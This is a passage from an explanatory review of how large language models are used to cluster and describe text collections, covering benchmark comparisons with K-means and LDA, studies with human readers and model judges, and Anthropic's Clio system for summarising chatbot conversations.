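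The differences for location and language are much larger than this. It would be natural to suppose that K-means failed only because it didn't know the goal, but Instructor is designed to follow instructions. It takes a written instruction with each text and is supposed to produce an embedding suited to that purpose, and Wang and colleagues gave it the goal in this form. Its clusters still scored 25 for language, which is what a grouping purely by topic would get. Each topic has 256 texts, with 64 in each of the four languages. A cluster that contains exactly one topic therefore has a precision of 64/256 for any language and a recall of 64/256, and its F1 is 25%. (Random clusters do slightly better because the pairing takes advantage of lucky overlaps.)

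Grouping texts by language is an artificial test, since simple software can identify the language of a text. The location result is more useful because it comes from real articles and a goal that a researcher might have. K-means partly recovers the location categories, probably because articles about the same country tend to share names and subjects, but Propose-Assign-Select scores more than 20 points higher.

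### The failure on writing style

Propose-Assign-Select scored only 31 for writing style, hardly better than chance. To make the texts, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4 write short news items on four subjects, including which sports improve your health. They then had Claude v1.3 rewrite the items as tweets, screenplays, raps and poems in four languages. The rewritten texts kept much of their original content, and GPT-3.5 described that content instead of the style, which helps to explain the low score.

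The result improved when GPT-4 replaced GPT-3.5 as the proposer and GPT-3.5 replaced Flan-T5 as the assigner. The table shows shortened descriptions from one run with each pair of models, with F1 in percent.

| Reference style | Older models | F1 | Stronger models | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twitter | health and wellness advice | 32 | instructional | 45 |
| Screenplay | news article | 42 | narrative or storytelling | 51 |
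| Rap | instructional text | 22 | rhymes and rhythm | 49 |
| Poem | artistic description | 28 | foreign languages | 34 |

The average rose to 45. "Narrative or storytelling" and "rhymes and rhythm" do describe style, but the second fits many poems as well as raps. Because each description is paired with only one category, the poems are left with a description of the texts' language. Both models changed at once, so the test doesn't show whether better descriptions or better assignment raised the average. The stronger models in this test are three years old, and current ones would probably recognise a screenplay more easily.

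### Mathematics problems and chatbot messages

The examples that most favor natural-language descriptions have no scores. For mathematics problems, Zhong and colleagues compare predicates such as "requires geometric reasoning" with keywords for K-means clusters, such as "asy, draw, axis, operatorname, tabular". The predicates are clearly easier to understand.

The two methods differ in how they form clusters as well as in how they describe them. The drawing code among the keywords suggests that this cluster may consist mostly of geometry problems. If so, K-means found a sensible group, and a language model could have labelled it well. The example shows that single words describe mathematics poorly, but not that K-means grouped the problems badly. An F1 score for both methods would have helped to settle whether it did, since the problems have known subjects, which Zhong and colleagues reduced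 to five by merging those that differ only in difficulty.

Zhong and colleagues made a similar comparison with LDA on messages to ChatGPT. One LDA topic had the top words "ar prompt description detailed". The purpose of the messages was hard to guess from these separate words, and Zhong and colleagues had to read the messages to find that people were asking for help writing prompts for an image generator ("ar" is probably a setting for the shape of the picture). Their own method described a group of such messages as requests for graphic design prompts.

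Zhong and colleagues admit that they "only eye-balled" the outputs in these comparisons and did not measure their usefulness. They add that scoring higher than a topic model on a benchmark may not make their method more useful in real applications. They also did not compare their tree of chatbot requests with the output of methods designed to build such trees, some of which are heavily engineered.

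### Whether the models had memorised the categories

The benchmark collections are older than the language models, so the models may have read the texts, and perhaps the category names, during training. A proposer that recognised AG News could list its four categories from memory without finding any pattern in the articles. Wang and colleagues accept that GPT-3.5 may have seen AG News, DBPedia and the *New York Times* articles, but they doubt that this explains their results. They have four main arguments:

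- Asking a model to propose clusters from a sample of texts was a new kind of task, so the training data are unlikely to have contained it for these collections.
- On DBPedia, the descriptions were reasonable but not identical to the official categories.
- The method found unusual topics in the machine-written texts, such as anime and workplace productivity.
- Deciding whether a description fits a text is ordinary classification, which language models do well anyway.

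The first argument is weak because a model only needs to have seen the category names, not the task itself, and those names appear wherever people describe the collection. In one test, GPT-4 could name the topics of the US bills without being given any of the bills.

The second argument is stronger. Zhong and colleagues' method, which also used GPT-3.5, produced the descriptions "historical buildings", "literary works" and "a specific species of plant or animal" for DBPedia. A model reciting the official list of categories would probably not have combined plants with animals.

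The machine-written texts are the best evidence, because they didn't exist when GPT-3.5 was trained. Propose-Assign-Select scored 98 on their topics, so it can find categories it hasn't memorised. But the four topics were very different, and K-means on E5 embeddings scored 96, so a harder collection of new texts would be a better test.

Some of the results for the bills could reflect memorization. When Zhong and colleagues simply asked GPT-3.5 for descriptions, its surface similarity on the bills was 0.47, higher than on DBPedia (0.44), the *New York Times* (0.40) or Wikipedia (0.34), but its F1 score was the lowest of all. We would expect this from a model that had memorized the topic names but had not identified which bills they covered. However, anyone familiar with legislatures could guess topics such as "health" and "defence", and GPT-4 gives half a mark to descriptions that are merely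 related to the reference.

Memorisation could also have raised the scores for K-means, so it didn't necessarily favour the methods that write descriptions. Wang and colleagues note that the training data for the embedding models E5 and Instructor included human-annotated collections, and some of these may have overlapped with the benchmark. An embedding model trained on labelled news articles will tend to separate those articles well by label.

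The problem is worse with newer models, because their training data probably include papers that list the benchmark's categories in full. Repeating the 2024 comparison today would require adding recent texts whose categories have never been published.

### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

Movva and colleagues tested Zhong and colleagues' method with GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, which is the closest thing to a rerun in the newer work described here. But they used the classification version, so their scores can't replace the ones from 2024.

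Other recent work uses larger sets of categories, with 77 in Bank77 and 150 in CLINC, whereas Wang and colleagues had tested their method with at most 50 clusters. The table gives clustering accuracies, in percent, from two works on these collections. ClusterFusion, by Xu and colleagues, writes its topics first and then sorts the texts by them. The K-means scores come from Diaz-Rodriguez.

| Method | Bank77 | CLINC |
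|---|---|---|
| K-means | 66.2 | 77.3 |
| ClusterFusion, with GPT-4o | 68.3 | 87.3 |

This is only a rough comparison, because the two works used different set-ups. The difference on Bank77 is too small to mean much, but the 10-point difference on CLINC suggests that methods based on descriptions may now group some texts better than plain K-means.

LLMEdgeRefine, which corrects ordinary clusters instead of defining them with descriptions, reached 86.8% on CLINC, almost the same as ClusterFusion. The descriptions may therefore not be the reason for ClusterFusion's accuracy. In both methods, a language model reads individual texts and decides where they belong. Someone who needs accurate clusters could get most of this benefit without using descriptions to define them, and add the descriptions at the end.

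Many newer comparisons have no known categories to recover. The 2026 version of *Mapping Scientific Literature with Large Language Models and Topic Modeling* covers 1,519 engineering articles from one journal. Its system forms K-means clusters from OpenAI embeddings, uses GPT-4o-mini to name and check them, and repeats the process for clusters on which several runs disagree. Its topics were more varied than those of established topic models, overlapped less, and were about as coherent. These measures don't show whether the articles are in the right groups.

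A manual check of a random subset of abstracts gave an accuracy of 75.9%. This is well above the 52.5% agreement described earlier for the same project, so the result presumably depends on how the checkers count a match or on which version of the system they tested. The system also recovered much of the journal's own classification without having seen it. In that classification, authors can choose a second field for their article. Using it as the reference categories for K-means and a topic model would give a comparison like the one from 2024, but on different texts.

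## Tests with human readers and language-model judges

A cluster can closely match a known category and still have a useless description. In 2023, Wang and colleagues tested descriptions with crowdworkers, using the 12 of their collections that had no reference categories. Each worker read a text and two descriptions, one of the text's cluster and one of a cluster that did not contain it, and chose the description more closely related to the text.

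For the text "The basketball competition is intense", a worker might choose between "is related to sports" and "is related to technology". With keywords, the choice might be between "players, body, game, heart, core" and "future, ai, energy, technology, paper". Wang and colleagues cut the written descriptions to about five words to roughly match the five-keyword lists in length. Three workers answered each question, and the majority's choice counted.

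| Explanation | Correct choices |
|---|---|
| Written descriptions (Propose-Assign-Select) | 80% |
| Keywords for K-means clusters | 71% |
| Keywords for LDA topics | 56% |

Guessing would be right half the time, so LDA's keywords helped only a little. The written descriptions did significantly better than both kinds of keywords.

But this doesn't show that the wording made the difference, because each method also formed its own clusters. If K-means puts a text about cooking in a cluster about football, no description of that cluster will help. K-means and LDA both had keywords, yet their scores differ by 15 points, more than the 9 points between K-means and the written descriptions. Propose-Assign-Select also had an advantage because it leaves out a third of the texts, probably including many of the hardest ones.

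To isolate the effect of wording, researchers would have to describe the same clusters with both lists of terms and written labels. Murray and colleagues did this in their label quiz, and the lists did slightly better.

Wang and colleagues also compared the clusters themselves, using a program to describe the K-means and LDA clusters in sentences so that the wording was similar for all methods. They then judged which of two descriptions was more relevant to the user's goal, without knowing which method each came from. Propose-Assign-Select won 30% of the comparisons with K-means and lost 12%, and the rest were ties. Against LDA, it won 51% and lost 13%. This suggests that its clusters suit the goal better, even when the other methods' clusters are also described in sentences.

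### Answering questions about a collection

People usually use topics to learn about a collection, and choosing between two labels doesn't measure that. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Describe the Haystack without Human Help* (2025), Li, Calvo-Bartolomé and colleagues asked 120 people questions about a collection before and after they explored it. One collection had 11,327 summaries of US bills. The other had 2,000 summaries of science fiction stories about contact with a non-human intelligence, which a language model wrote around themes and answers the researchers had chosen.

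There were six questions about the bills, such as "What do policies about land use and wildlife have in common?", and four about the stories. A good answer had to combine several documents. Participants first answered from their own knowledge, and then again with a search bar and one of four tools:

- LDA, with 65 topics shown as keywords.
- TopicGPT, which builds a list of described topics by reading documents one at a time.
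- LLooM, which finds concepts in short summaries of the texts.
- BASS, Li and colleagues' own tool, which starts with no topics. It picks a document, and a language model summarises it and suggests three labels. The user accepts one, changes it or writes another. A classifier learns from these choices and labels the remaining documents.

Each combination of tool and collection had 15 participants. BASS users needed to label only about 50 documents.

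Li and colleagues also compared the resulting clusters with the known categories, using purity, the adjusted Rand index (ARI) and normalised mutual information (NMI). The BASS scores are averages over its users.

| Collection | Tool | Topics | Purity | ARI | NMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US bills | LDA | 65 | 0.70 | 0.27 | 0.47 |
| | TopicGPT | 73 | 0.52 | 0.23 | 0.42 |
| | LLooM | 44 | 0.23 | 0.16 | 0.14 |
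| | BASS | 46 | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.54 |
| Stories | LDA | 65 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| | TopicGPT | 4 | 0.35 | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| | LLooM | 269 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.19 |
| | BASS | 53 | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.69 |

LDA beat both automatic tools that use language models on every score. BASS did best overall on the bills. Its scores for the stories are hard to reconcile, because a purity of 0.28 means its clusters were very mixed, while an NMI of 0.69 means they were strongly related to the stories' categories. LLooM scored low partly because it is designed to find concepts that texts share, not to divide the collection into separate groups.

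These differences had little effect on people's answers. Li and colleagues scored each answer by how similar its embedding was to that of a reference answer. Scores improved with every tool. The tools differed significantly on the stories but not on the bills, and the language-model tools had no clear overall advantage over LDA on either.

The second measure, consistency, is how similar the answers within a group are to each other. It improved with every tool except LLooM, again without significant differences between tools.

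With only 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. Embeddings may also give similar scores to a thoughtful answer and a superficial one on the same subject. No group had the search bar alone, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the topics rather than from searching and reading.

Li and colleagues therefore also had three annotators compare each pair of answers to the same question and choose the better one, without knowing which tools the participants had used. Under the written criteria, the best answers drew together several documents. The annotators agreed fairly well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.73 for the bills and 0.76 for the stories (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect).

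To turn these choices into a ranking, Li and colleagues used a Bradley–Terry model, which gives each tool a strength $\pi$ and assumes that

$$P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\pi_A-\pi_B)}}$$

The answers from BASS users ranked first for both collections. For the bills, the answers from all three tools that use language models ranked above those from LDA. For the stories, the answers from TopicGPT did not rank above those from LDA.

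### Topics that are too general

TopicGPT did badly on the stories because it found only one main topic, "Science and Technology", and three subtopics. One subtopic, "Non-Human Intelligence", fits nearly every story. In a separate trial on mathematics problems, TopicGPT produced a topic about agricultural policy. Li and colleagues blame its inflexible prompts, and the topic may well have come from an example about legislation in the prompt.

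LLooM found more specific themes in the stories, such as "Existential Reevaluation", but it sometimes put documents under the wrong theme. For example, users found a document about Medicaid, the US health programme for people with low incomes, under "Environmental Efforts".

The bills were also unusually easy for a language model. When Li and colleagues asked GPT-4 to list the bills' likely topics without showing it any bills, it listed 20, and over 95% of them matched the real categories. For the stories, at most two of the topics it listed matched. TopicGPT's good results on the bills may therefore partly reflect information about Congress that GPT-4 learned in training. Private company records or unusual research interviews would probably produce results more like those for the stories.

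People can correct topics like these, but it takes effort. BASS users accepted the suggested labels 93% of the time on the bills and 62% of the time on the stories, so their supervision mattered more on the unfamiliar collection. Some found the reading overwhelming or didn't know when to stop. Li and colleagues estimate these costs for 10,000 documents:

| Tool | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| LDA | 5 minutes | Free |
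| LLooM | 30 minutes | $40 |
| TopicGPT | 9 hours | $65 |
| BASS | about 1 hour | $30, including $20 for the user's time |

### Do people learn more from sentences?

People like written descriptions. Li and colleagues' participants were more satisfied with the tools that use language models, and more confident in the answers they wrote with them. Two LDA users said the keywords were confusing and overwhelming at first, though others liked being free to name the topics themselves.

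*Topic Modelling* (2024) describes an earlier study in which people searching for documents found phrases easier to interpret than lists of terms. *LLM-Assisted Topic Reduction for BERTopic on Social Media Data* (Janssens et al., 2025) cites another study in which people often preferred ChatGPT's labels for LDA topics to human-written ones.

But people can easily repeat a readable description without understanding it. On the bills, 13% of TopicGPT's users, 7% of BASS's and 5% of LLooM's copied topic descriptions word for word into their answers, though that is only one or two people in each group of 15. Copying makes answers more alike, so it can raise the consistency score even if nobody has learned anything. LDA users can't copy as easily, because a list of keywords doesn't look like an answer.

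The blind comparison of answers is the best evidence that descriptions help people learn. Copying can't easily explain the result, because copied descriptions earned only 2 points out of 5 under the annotators' criteria. But participants who read fluent descriptions may have written more fluent answers, and the annotators may have rewarded that. The advantage over LDA was also less consistent on the stories, where the language models had less prior knowledge. Overall, the evidence that descriptions save people effort is fairly strong, but the evidence that they help people understand a collection better is much weaker.

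Keywords do better than expected, perhaps partly because people are good at making sense of them. In *Objectifying the Subjective*, Hingmire, Li and colleagues (2025) studied how people do this. They showed topics from research papers to 12 people, topics from US Senate speeches to 14, and topics from programming questions to 10. Each person read the 25 most probable words of a topic, wrote a label, rated statements such as "This topic is easy to label", and explained their answers.

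People tended to focus on a few striking words and then adjust their interpretation to fit the others, giving little weight to which words were most probable. They took 5.5 minutes on average to read and rate one topic, so 65 topics would take about six hours. Hingmire and colleagues argue that a rating alone doesn't show how someone understood a topic, and that two people can reasonably label the same topic differently.

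They also discuss two topics from an earlier survey about immigration. The survey's researchers labelled one topic "Crime, small amount of jail time, then deportation" and the other "No prison, deportation". The keywords for the second include "prison", "serv", "time" and "sentence", so a reader with only this list would probably conclude that the topic was in favour of prison. Written descriptions have an advantage here because a list of single words can't express "no prison".

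### ProxAnn: naming a category and applying it

Social scientists who use topic models usually read some of the texts in a topic, decide what they have in common, and then apply that category to other texts. Hoyle and colleagues based their test, ProxAnn, on this process. Each participant works on one topic:

1. Label. Name the category after reading the topic's keywords and some of its documents.
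2. Fit. Read seven other documents, some that the model links strongly to the topic and some that it links weakly, and rate from 1 to 5 how well each fits the category.
3. Rank. Put the documents from the second step in order, from the most to the least representative.

A participant who has named a category of bills "healthcare" might give a bill on coronavirus preparedness a 5 but one on meat inspection only a 3. If the topic is clear, other participants should give similar ratings. If the model has also sorted the documents well, it should link the coronavirus bill to the topic more strongly than the meat inspection bill.

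Hoyle and colleagues tested LDA, BERTopic and the contextualised topic model (CTM), a neural network that uses embeddings. The older correlated topic model is a different method with the same abbreviation. Each model had 50 topics for Wikipedia articles and 50 for US bills, and people judged eight topics from each set of 50. At least four people worked on each topic, and an unrelated review of kitchen sponges among the documents helped to catch careless participants. The table shows agreement among participants, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

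| Topics | Wikipedia: fit | Wikipedia: rank | Bills: fit | Bills: rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LDA | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.31 | 0.49 |
| Contextualised topic model | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| BERTopic | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Wikipedia's own categories | 0.80 | 0.86 | | |

The last row comes from a pilot study that used real categories instead of a model's topics. The high agreement there suggests people understood the task, so low agreement elsewhere probably means the topics are unclear. Agreement was lower on the bills, which require more specialised knowledge. Hoyle and colleagues advise against using alpha to rank the models, because it varies a lot between topics and can be low even when nearly everyone gives the same rating.

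Hoyle and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare people's ratings with the models' own scores. Seven documents form 21 pairs. If a participant and the model order 16 pairs the same way and 5 the opposite way, tau is (16 − 5)/21, or 0.52. On Wikipedia, LDA's scores agreed most with people's ratings and BERTopic's agreed least, with a negative tau for several BERTopic topics. This is the main evidence for the researchers' finding that LDA does at least as well as the newer models.

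The comparison may be a little unfair to BERTopic, which assigns each document to a cluster before estimating how strongly it is linked to each topic. When Hoyle and colleagues looked only at whether a document belonged to a topic, BERTopic's results tended to match people's judgments better than the other methods' did. LDA therefore seems better at ranking documents by relevance, but not necessarily at sorting them into groups.

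ProxAnn left out TopicGPT and LLooM, which don't give each document a comparable score for every topic. All participants saw keywords and wrote their own labels, so the results don't show whether a written description would have helped. Researchers could test this by adapting ProxAnn so that participants read only a language model's description instead of seeing keywords and writing a label. The description would be good if those participants then chose the right documents.

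### A language model in place of the participant

Hoyle and colleagues also gave the three tasks to language models. For the fit step, the score is the average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model gives each one. If it gives 4 and 5 a probability of 50% each, the score is 4.5. For the rank step, the language model compares the documents two at a time, and a Bradley–Terry model turns its choices into a ranking. The language model compares each pair twice, once in each order, because language models can favour an answer because of its position.

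The larger models' answers usually correlated with people's at a tau of about 0.5 or more, about as closely as people's answers correlated with each other. Hoyle and colleagues also estimated how often a language model agreed with the other participants at least as well as a randomly chosen participant did. For judgements of single documents, GPT-4o mini's rate ranged from 56% for fit on Wikipedia to 71% for rank on the bills. The rate for the small model Llama 3.1 8B was 22% for fit on Wikipedia.

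Researchers often want to know which topics or models are best, and the language models were less successful at this. The table shows how well each ranking of topics correlates (Kendall's tau) with people's ranking from good to bad. The row for one participant compares each person with the average of the others. NPMI is the older score based on how often a topic's words occur together.

| Judge | Wikipedia: fit | Wikipedia: rank | Bills: fit | Bills: rank |
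|---|---|---|---|---|
| One participant | 0.41 | 0.34 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| NPMI | −0.15 | −0.18 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

GPT-4o mini is clearly more useful than NPMI, but neither the model nor a single participant reliably identifies the best topics. Hoyle and colleagues point out that their method replaces only one participant. Disagreement among several people is a strong sign of a bad topic, and running the same model several times may not reproduce that disagreement.

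### Short texts and random clusters

LDA depends on words occurring together, and very short texts contain few words that do. *Human-Interpretable Clustering of Short-Text Using Large Language Models* (Miller and Alexander, 2024) compares LDA with two embedding methods on 38,639 Twitter biographies of at most 160 characters each. One method used MiniLM, a small language model trained on a large amount of other text, and the other used doc2vec, an older method that learns its embeddings only from the biographies. Each method produced ten clusters, and Miller and Alexander also made ten at random.

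Thirty-nine reviewers saw the ten most common or most probable words and 20 biographies from each cluster. They named the cluster or wrote "None", then rated their confidence in the name and how well the words and biographies fitted together. The MiniLM clusters had the highest ratings on every question. The LDA clusters did better than random clusters, and the doc2vec clusters did worse than random. One doc2vec cluster, for example, contained biographies that used rare words, a pattern the reviewers didn't notice.

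The random clusters are the most useful part of this study, because without them all four methods would have seemed to work. People rated their top words as quite coherent, almost as highly as those of the real clusters. Everyone in the collection had mentioned Donald Trump on Twitter, so political words were common in every cluster, and "politics" was a reasonable name even for a random one. But the random clusters had almost no words that were unusually common compared with the whole collection, while every MiniLM cluster had many.

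Miller and Alexander then had ChatGPT name every cluster 39 times. Its names for the MiniLM clusters were mostly similar to people's. ChatGPT's names were also more consistent, which isn't surprising because one model wrote them all. People did better on a cluster of biographies containing many emojis, because they noticed the emojis while ChatGPT named the cluster after what the biographies were about.

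ChatGPT also named a cluster that most people had refused to name. Miller and Alexander, who call this cluster "General", think people missed a real pattern because they tend to focus on one feature, such as politics. The cluster has many distinctive words, which supports this to some extent. But language models also name incoherent clusters, so the name isn't good evidence that the cluster has a clear subject.

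*A Comparative Evaluation of Structural Topic Models and BERTopic* (2026) also favours embeddings for short texts. In survey answers, BERTopic found clearer topics, such as housing and debt, than a structural topic model (a relative of LDA) did. Only the researchers themselves judged the word lists, but together with the Twitter study, this finding suggests that LDA's good results in ProxAnn may not apply to short texts.

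### Judging topics without a reference

The surface similarity score used by Zhong and colleagues needs a correct description for comparison. Most real collections don't have one, so researchers have tried asking language models to judge topics directly. In *Revisiting Automated Topic Model Evaluation with Large Language Models*, Stammbach, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT on 300 topics that people had already judged. ChatGPT rated how related a topic's words were, from 1 to 3, and in a separate task looked for an intruder word, one that didn't belong with the others. The table shows how closely each judge's results correlated with people's, and the last column shows how well groups of people agreed with each other.

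| Task | ChatGPT | NPMI | Other people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating the words | 0.59 | 0.44 | 0.65 |
| Finding the intruder | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.64 |

ChatGPT's ratings agreed with people's ratings nearly as closely as people's ratings agreed with each other. On the second task, ChatGPT found 72.2% of the intruders and people found 71.2%, but they often succeeded on different topics. A judge can therefore match people's overall accuracy but poorly predict which topics people will understand.

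Stammbach and colleagues also used ChatGPT to choose the number of topics. They ran LDA with 20 different settings, from 20 to 400 topics, and tried two ways of selecting the best one:

- ChatGPT rated the words of some topics in each model.
- ChatGPT labelled the ten most probable documents of some topics in each model, and a program measured how often the labels within a topic were the same.

Stammbach and colleagues tested two ways of using a language model to choose the number of topics for a collection of US bills with 21 known categories. Rating each topic's words suggested 100 topics, while labelling documents suggested 20, which also gave the best adjusted Rand index. They had used the bills to choose their prompt, but labelling documents also worked better on Wikipedia articles. Rating the words did not identify the models that had sorted the documents best. Rating written descriptions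 alone could fail in the same way, so a judge should also read some of each cluster's texts.

*Model Directions, Not Words* (Zheng, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2025) presents a kind of LDA that replaces words with features from inside a language model. Each feature has a short written description, such as "references to labor conditions and economic structures". The judge, GPT-4.1, reads a document and the topics that two topic models assigned to it, then picks the set that describes the document better.

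Zheng and colleagues ran these comparisons in two ways. In the first, they showed GPT-4.1 keywords for LDA's topics and feature descriptions for the new model's. In the second, a language model first summarised both models' topics in sentences, so the wording was similar. The table gives the chance, calculated from the published scores, that GPT-4.1 picks the new model's topics over LDA's.

| Collection | Keywords against feature descriptions | Sentences on both sides |
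|---|---|---|
| US bills | 25% | 59% |
| Wikipedia articles | 59% | 61% |
| Poems | 63% | 52% |
| Emotional Reddit comments | 84% | 74% |
| Short stories | 82% | 79% |

This comes closer than Wang and colleagues' test to separating the topics from their wording. On the Reddit comments and short stories, the new model kept most of its advantage when the topics on both sides were described in sentences, so its topics do seem to suit those texts better. On the bills, LDA's keywords beat the feature descriptions three times out of four, and Zheng and colleagues think this is because the keywords were more specific. A written phrase can therefore be less informative than a good list of words.

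Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4.1's judgments with those of 68 people, using Wikipedia articles and poems. The rankings of eight topic models based on each set of judgments had correlations between 0.76 and 0.95. These are much higher than ProxAnn's, but ranking whole models by their average results is easier than judging individual topics. Like ProxAnn, the study leaves out TopicGPT, because it is expensive to run.

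### When the same kind of model writes and grades

Many of these systems use similar language models to write descriptions and to grade them. If a judge gives higher scores to its own writing, it could rate a fluent description above an accurate one. No study described here measures this bias for cluster descriptions, but there is evidence from other tasks.

*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) tested whether language models favour their own medical answers by comparing how a model ranked its own answer with how other models ranked the same answer. Every model ranked its own answer higher than the others did. Even Qwen, whose answers came first in less than 1% of all judgements, ranked them higher than the other models did. Hiding the models' names reduced the bias by only about 8%, so the models seem to prefer something about the answers themselves.

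A judge can also prefer its own answers because they are better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out that a strong model compared with a much weaker one may be right to choose its own answer every time. Many earlier studies did not separate such correct choices from bias. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* partly avoids this problem because its judges all rank the same answer.

A judge may favour descriptions written by even a different model from the same company. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites several studies in which judges favoured models from their own family or models that behave similarly, and proposes a way to correct for differences in quality when judges from several families compare the same answers. The 2024 benchmark used GPT-3.5 to write descriptions and GPT-4, also from OpenAI, to grade them. This could have raised the surface similarity scores, although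 the reference descriptions provided a check on this that a judge without references would lack.

The model that writes a description and the model that judges it can also make the same mistake. If one model describes a cluster of sarcastic restaurant reviews as "praises the service", a similar model might also take the sarcasm literally and confirm that the description fits every review. Hiding which model wrote the description wouldn't help, nor would averaging over many runs. Researchers are more likely to catch such mistakes if they use a judge from a different model family and have people check a sample of its decisions on individual texts. They can also include some random clusters, as Miller and Alexander did, to see whether the judge accepts those too.

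## Use in studying AI systems

Cluster descriptions can give an overview of the messages sent to a company's chatbot, which are far too many for its staff to read, or of the thousands of answer pairs that someone comparing two models may have. Researchers also use written descriptions to name the features that a neural network computes internally. These descriptions show what some texts have in common, or what tends to occur together, but not why.

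### What people ask chatbots

Zhong and colleagues sorted opening messages to ChatGPT from the WildChat collection into a tree with six main categories, most with about four subcategories. The descriptions below are shortened.

| Main category | One of its subcategories |
|---|---|
| Screenplays | Role-playing with existing characters |
| Help with writing or editing text | Short replies to a message |
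| Feedback or evaluation | Correcting grammar and spelling |
| Code and scripts | Debugging |
| Prompts for image generators | Graphic design prompts |
| Information on a topic | Definitions and distinctions |

LDA had described the graphic design requests only with the words "ar prompt description detailed". The tree also groups requests across languages. The example for debugging is in Chinese, and the one for writing new code is in English. LDA would probably have separated them because they share few words.

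The categories all describe what users want because the prompt for the proposer required it. For example, the prompt ruled out "refers to pop culture" but allowed a request for information about something in pop culture. Zhong and colleagues suggest that developers could use such a tree to collect suitable training data or to ban harmful uses they hadn't foreseen.

### Clio

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study conversations with its chatbot Claude without having staff read them. Clio has four main steps:

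1. A language model answers a question about each conversation, such as what the user is asking for, and leaves out private details.
2. Clio embeds these answers and divides them into clusters with K-means, sometimes thousands of them.
3. Claude reads a sample of the answers in each cluster and writes a title and a summary.
4. Clio groups the clusters into broader ones, using K-means and Claude again, until a few dozen remain at the top.

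This is ordinary labelling after clustering, but the first step lets the user state a goal. Asking about the user's style of prompting instead of the task gives K-means different texts, so it forms different clusters. The method also needs only one call per conversation, plus a few for the titles. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that 100,000 conversations would cost about $49. Zhong and colleagues needed roughly as many calls for 1,024 messages as this method needs for those 100,000 conversations.

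To protect privacy, Clio discards clusters that come from too few conversations or accounts, and a model removes any whose summary contains private information. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such summaries, gives fewer than 50 chats as an example of too few. In Tamkin and colleagues' own check of 5,000 conversations, an automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the originals, 1.5% of the first-step answers and none of the cluster summaries.

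In a sample of a million conversations with Claude, the largest category was web and mobile app development, which made up over 10% of conversations. Conversations in Japanese were more likely than average to be about elder care, though people who write to Claude in Japanese may not be typical of Japanese speakers.

Tamkin and colleagues also ran Clio on WildChat and, like Zhong and colleagues, found many requests for image-generation prompts, so two quite different methods produced the same finding. But in Clio's output, these requests made up most of a top-level category called "Generate diverse digital content and marketing materials", and someone who read only that title would not know about them.

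### How accurate Clio is

Tamkin and colleagues checked Clio's steps by hand on real conversations, half chosen at random and half flagged as potentially harmful. They also tested the system on conversations Claude had written about known subjects.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Accurate summaries of 200 real conversations | 96% |
| Accurate cluster titles, random conversations | 99% |
| Accurate cluster titles, flagged conversations | 96% |
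| Conversations that didn't clearly belong in their cluster | 3% |
| Artificial conversations placed in the right one of 20 ordinary categories | 94% |
| Artificial conversations placed in the right one of 18 harmful categories | 84% |

The 94% is less impressive than it looks because Clio was given the 20 correct categories. It formed its small clusters without help, but then only had to match each one to a category. The result shows that the small clusters rarely mixed subjects, but it doesn't show that Clio would have found the 20 categories itself. When Clio built its own top-level categories, most were sensible, but it put many questions about geopolitics under "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues".

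Real conversations are also less tidy than artificial ones that start from a single narrow topic. The main fault in the summaries was leaving out some requests from long conversations. K-means works only from the summary, so an omitted request can't affect the clusters.

### Finding misuse

Anthropic's safety staff use Clio with the size limits and privacy check on clusters switched off, and they can trace a cluster back to the accounts behind it. One large cluster contained requests from many different accounts for search-engine keywords on a single topic, though no single conversation broke the rules. The cluster led staff to investigate the accounts, where they found evidence of coordination. They concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam and removed them. Tamkin and colleagues say that Anthropic takes no automatic action based on clusters alone.

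They also used Clio to find mistakes in the classifiers that flag harmful conversations. Claude rated how concerning each conversation was, from 1 to 5, and they looked for clusters where the ratings and the flags disagreed. The classifiers had wrongly flagged combat statistics for Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with job applications, perhaps because these requests contain personal details. The classifiers had also often missed translations of sexually explicit text. Some of the disagreements could be Claude's mistakes, although its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.84 on 200 conversations.

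Rare misuse is much harder to find this way. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 involves a particular crime. A sample of 1,024 messages has only about a 10% chance of containing one. A sample of 100,000 would contain about ten, which a minimum cluster size of 50 would remove. Without that minimum, K-means might put the ten in a larger cluster, whose title would describe the majority.

Zhong and colleagues' method has a similar bias, because a predicate that is true of very few texts hardly reduces the method's loss. If it selects six predicates, they will nearly always describe common uses.

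Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse and can't prove that a behaviour is absent. Their artificial collections average about 1,000 conversations per category, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well Clio handles rare categories.

### Questions on which people prefer one model

Two models can have the same overall rating but different strengths. In 2024, Meta's Llama 3 70B and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus had similar ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. Zhong and colleagues labelled users' questions from the site by which model's answer the user preferred, then fitted their classifier with three predicates.

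Users tended to prefer Llama when the prompt "asks an open-ended or thought-provoking question", and Claude when the prompt "presents a technical question" or "contains code snippets". The people who run Chatbot Arena had reached much the same conclusion by hand, which is good evidence that the pattern is real.

The predicates describe the questions, though, and not the answers. They don't show whether Claude's code was more often correct, better explained or just better laid out. The apparent effect of code could even come from something else that differs between the questions. These invented figures show how often users might prefer Llama:

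| Length of question | Questions with code | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short | 6 of 10 | 50 of 90 |
| Long | 27 of 90 | 2 of 10 |
| All | 33 of 100 | 52 of 100 |

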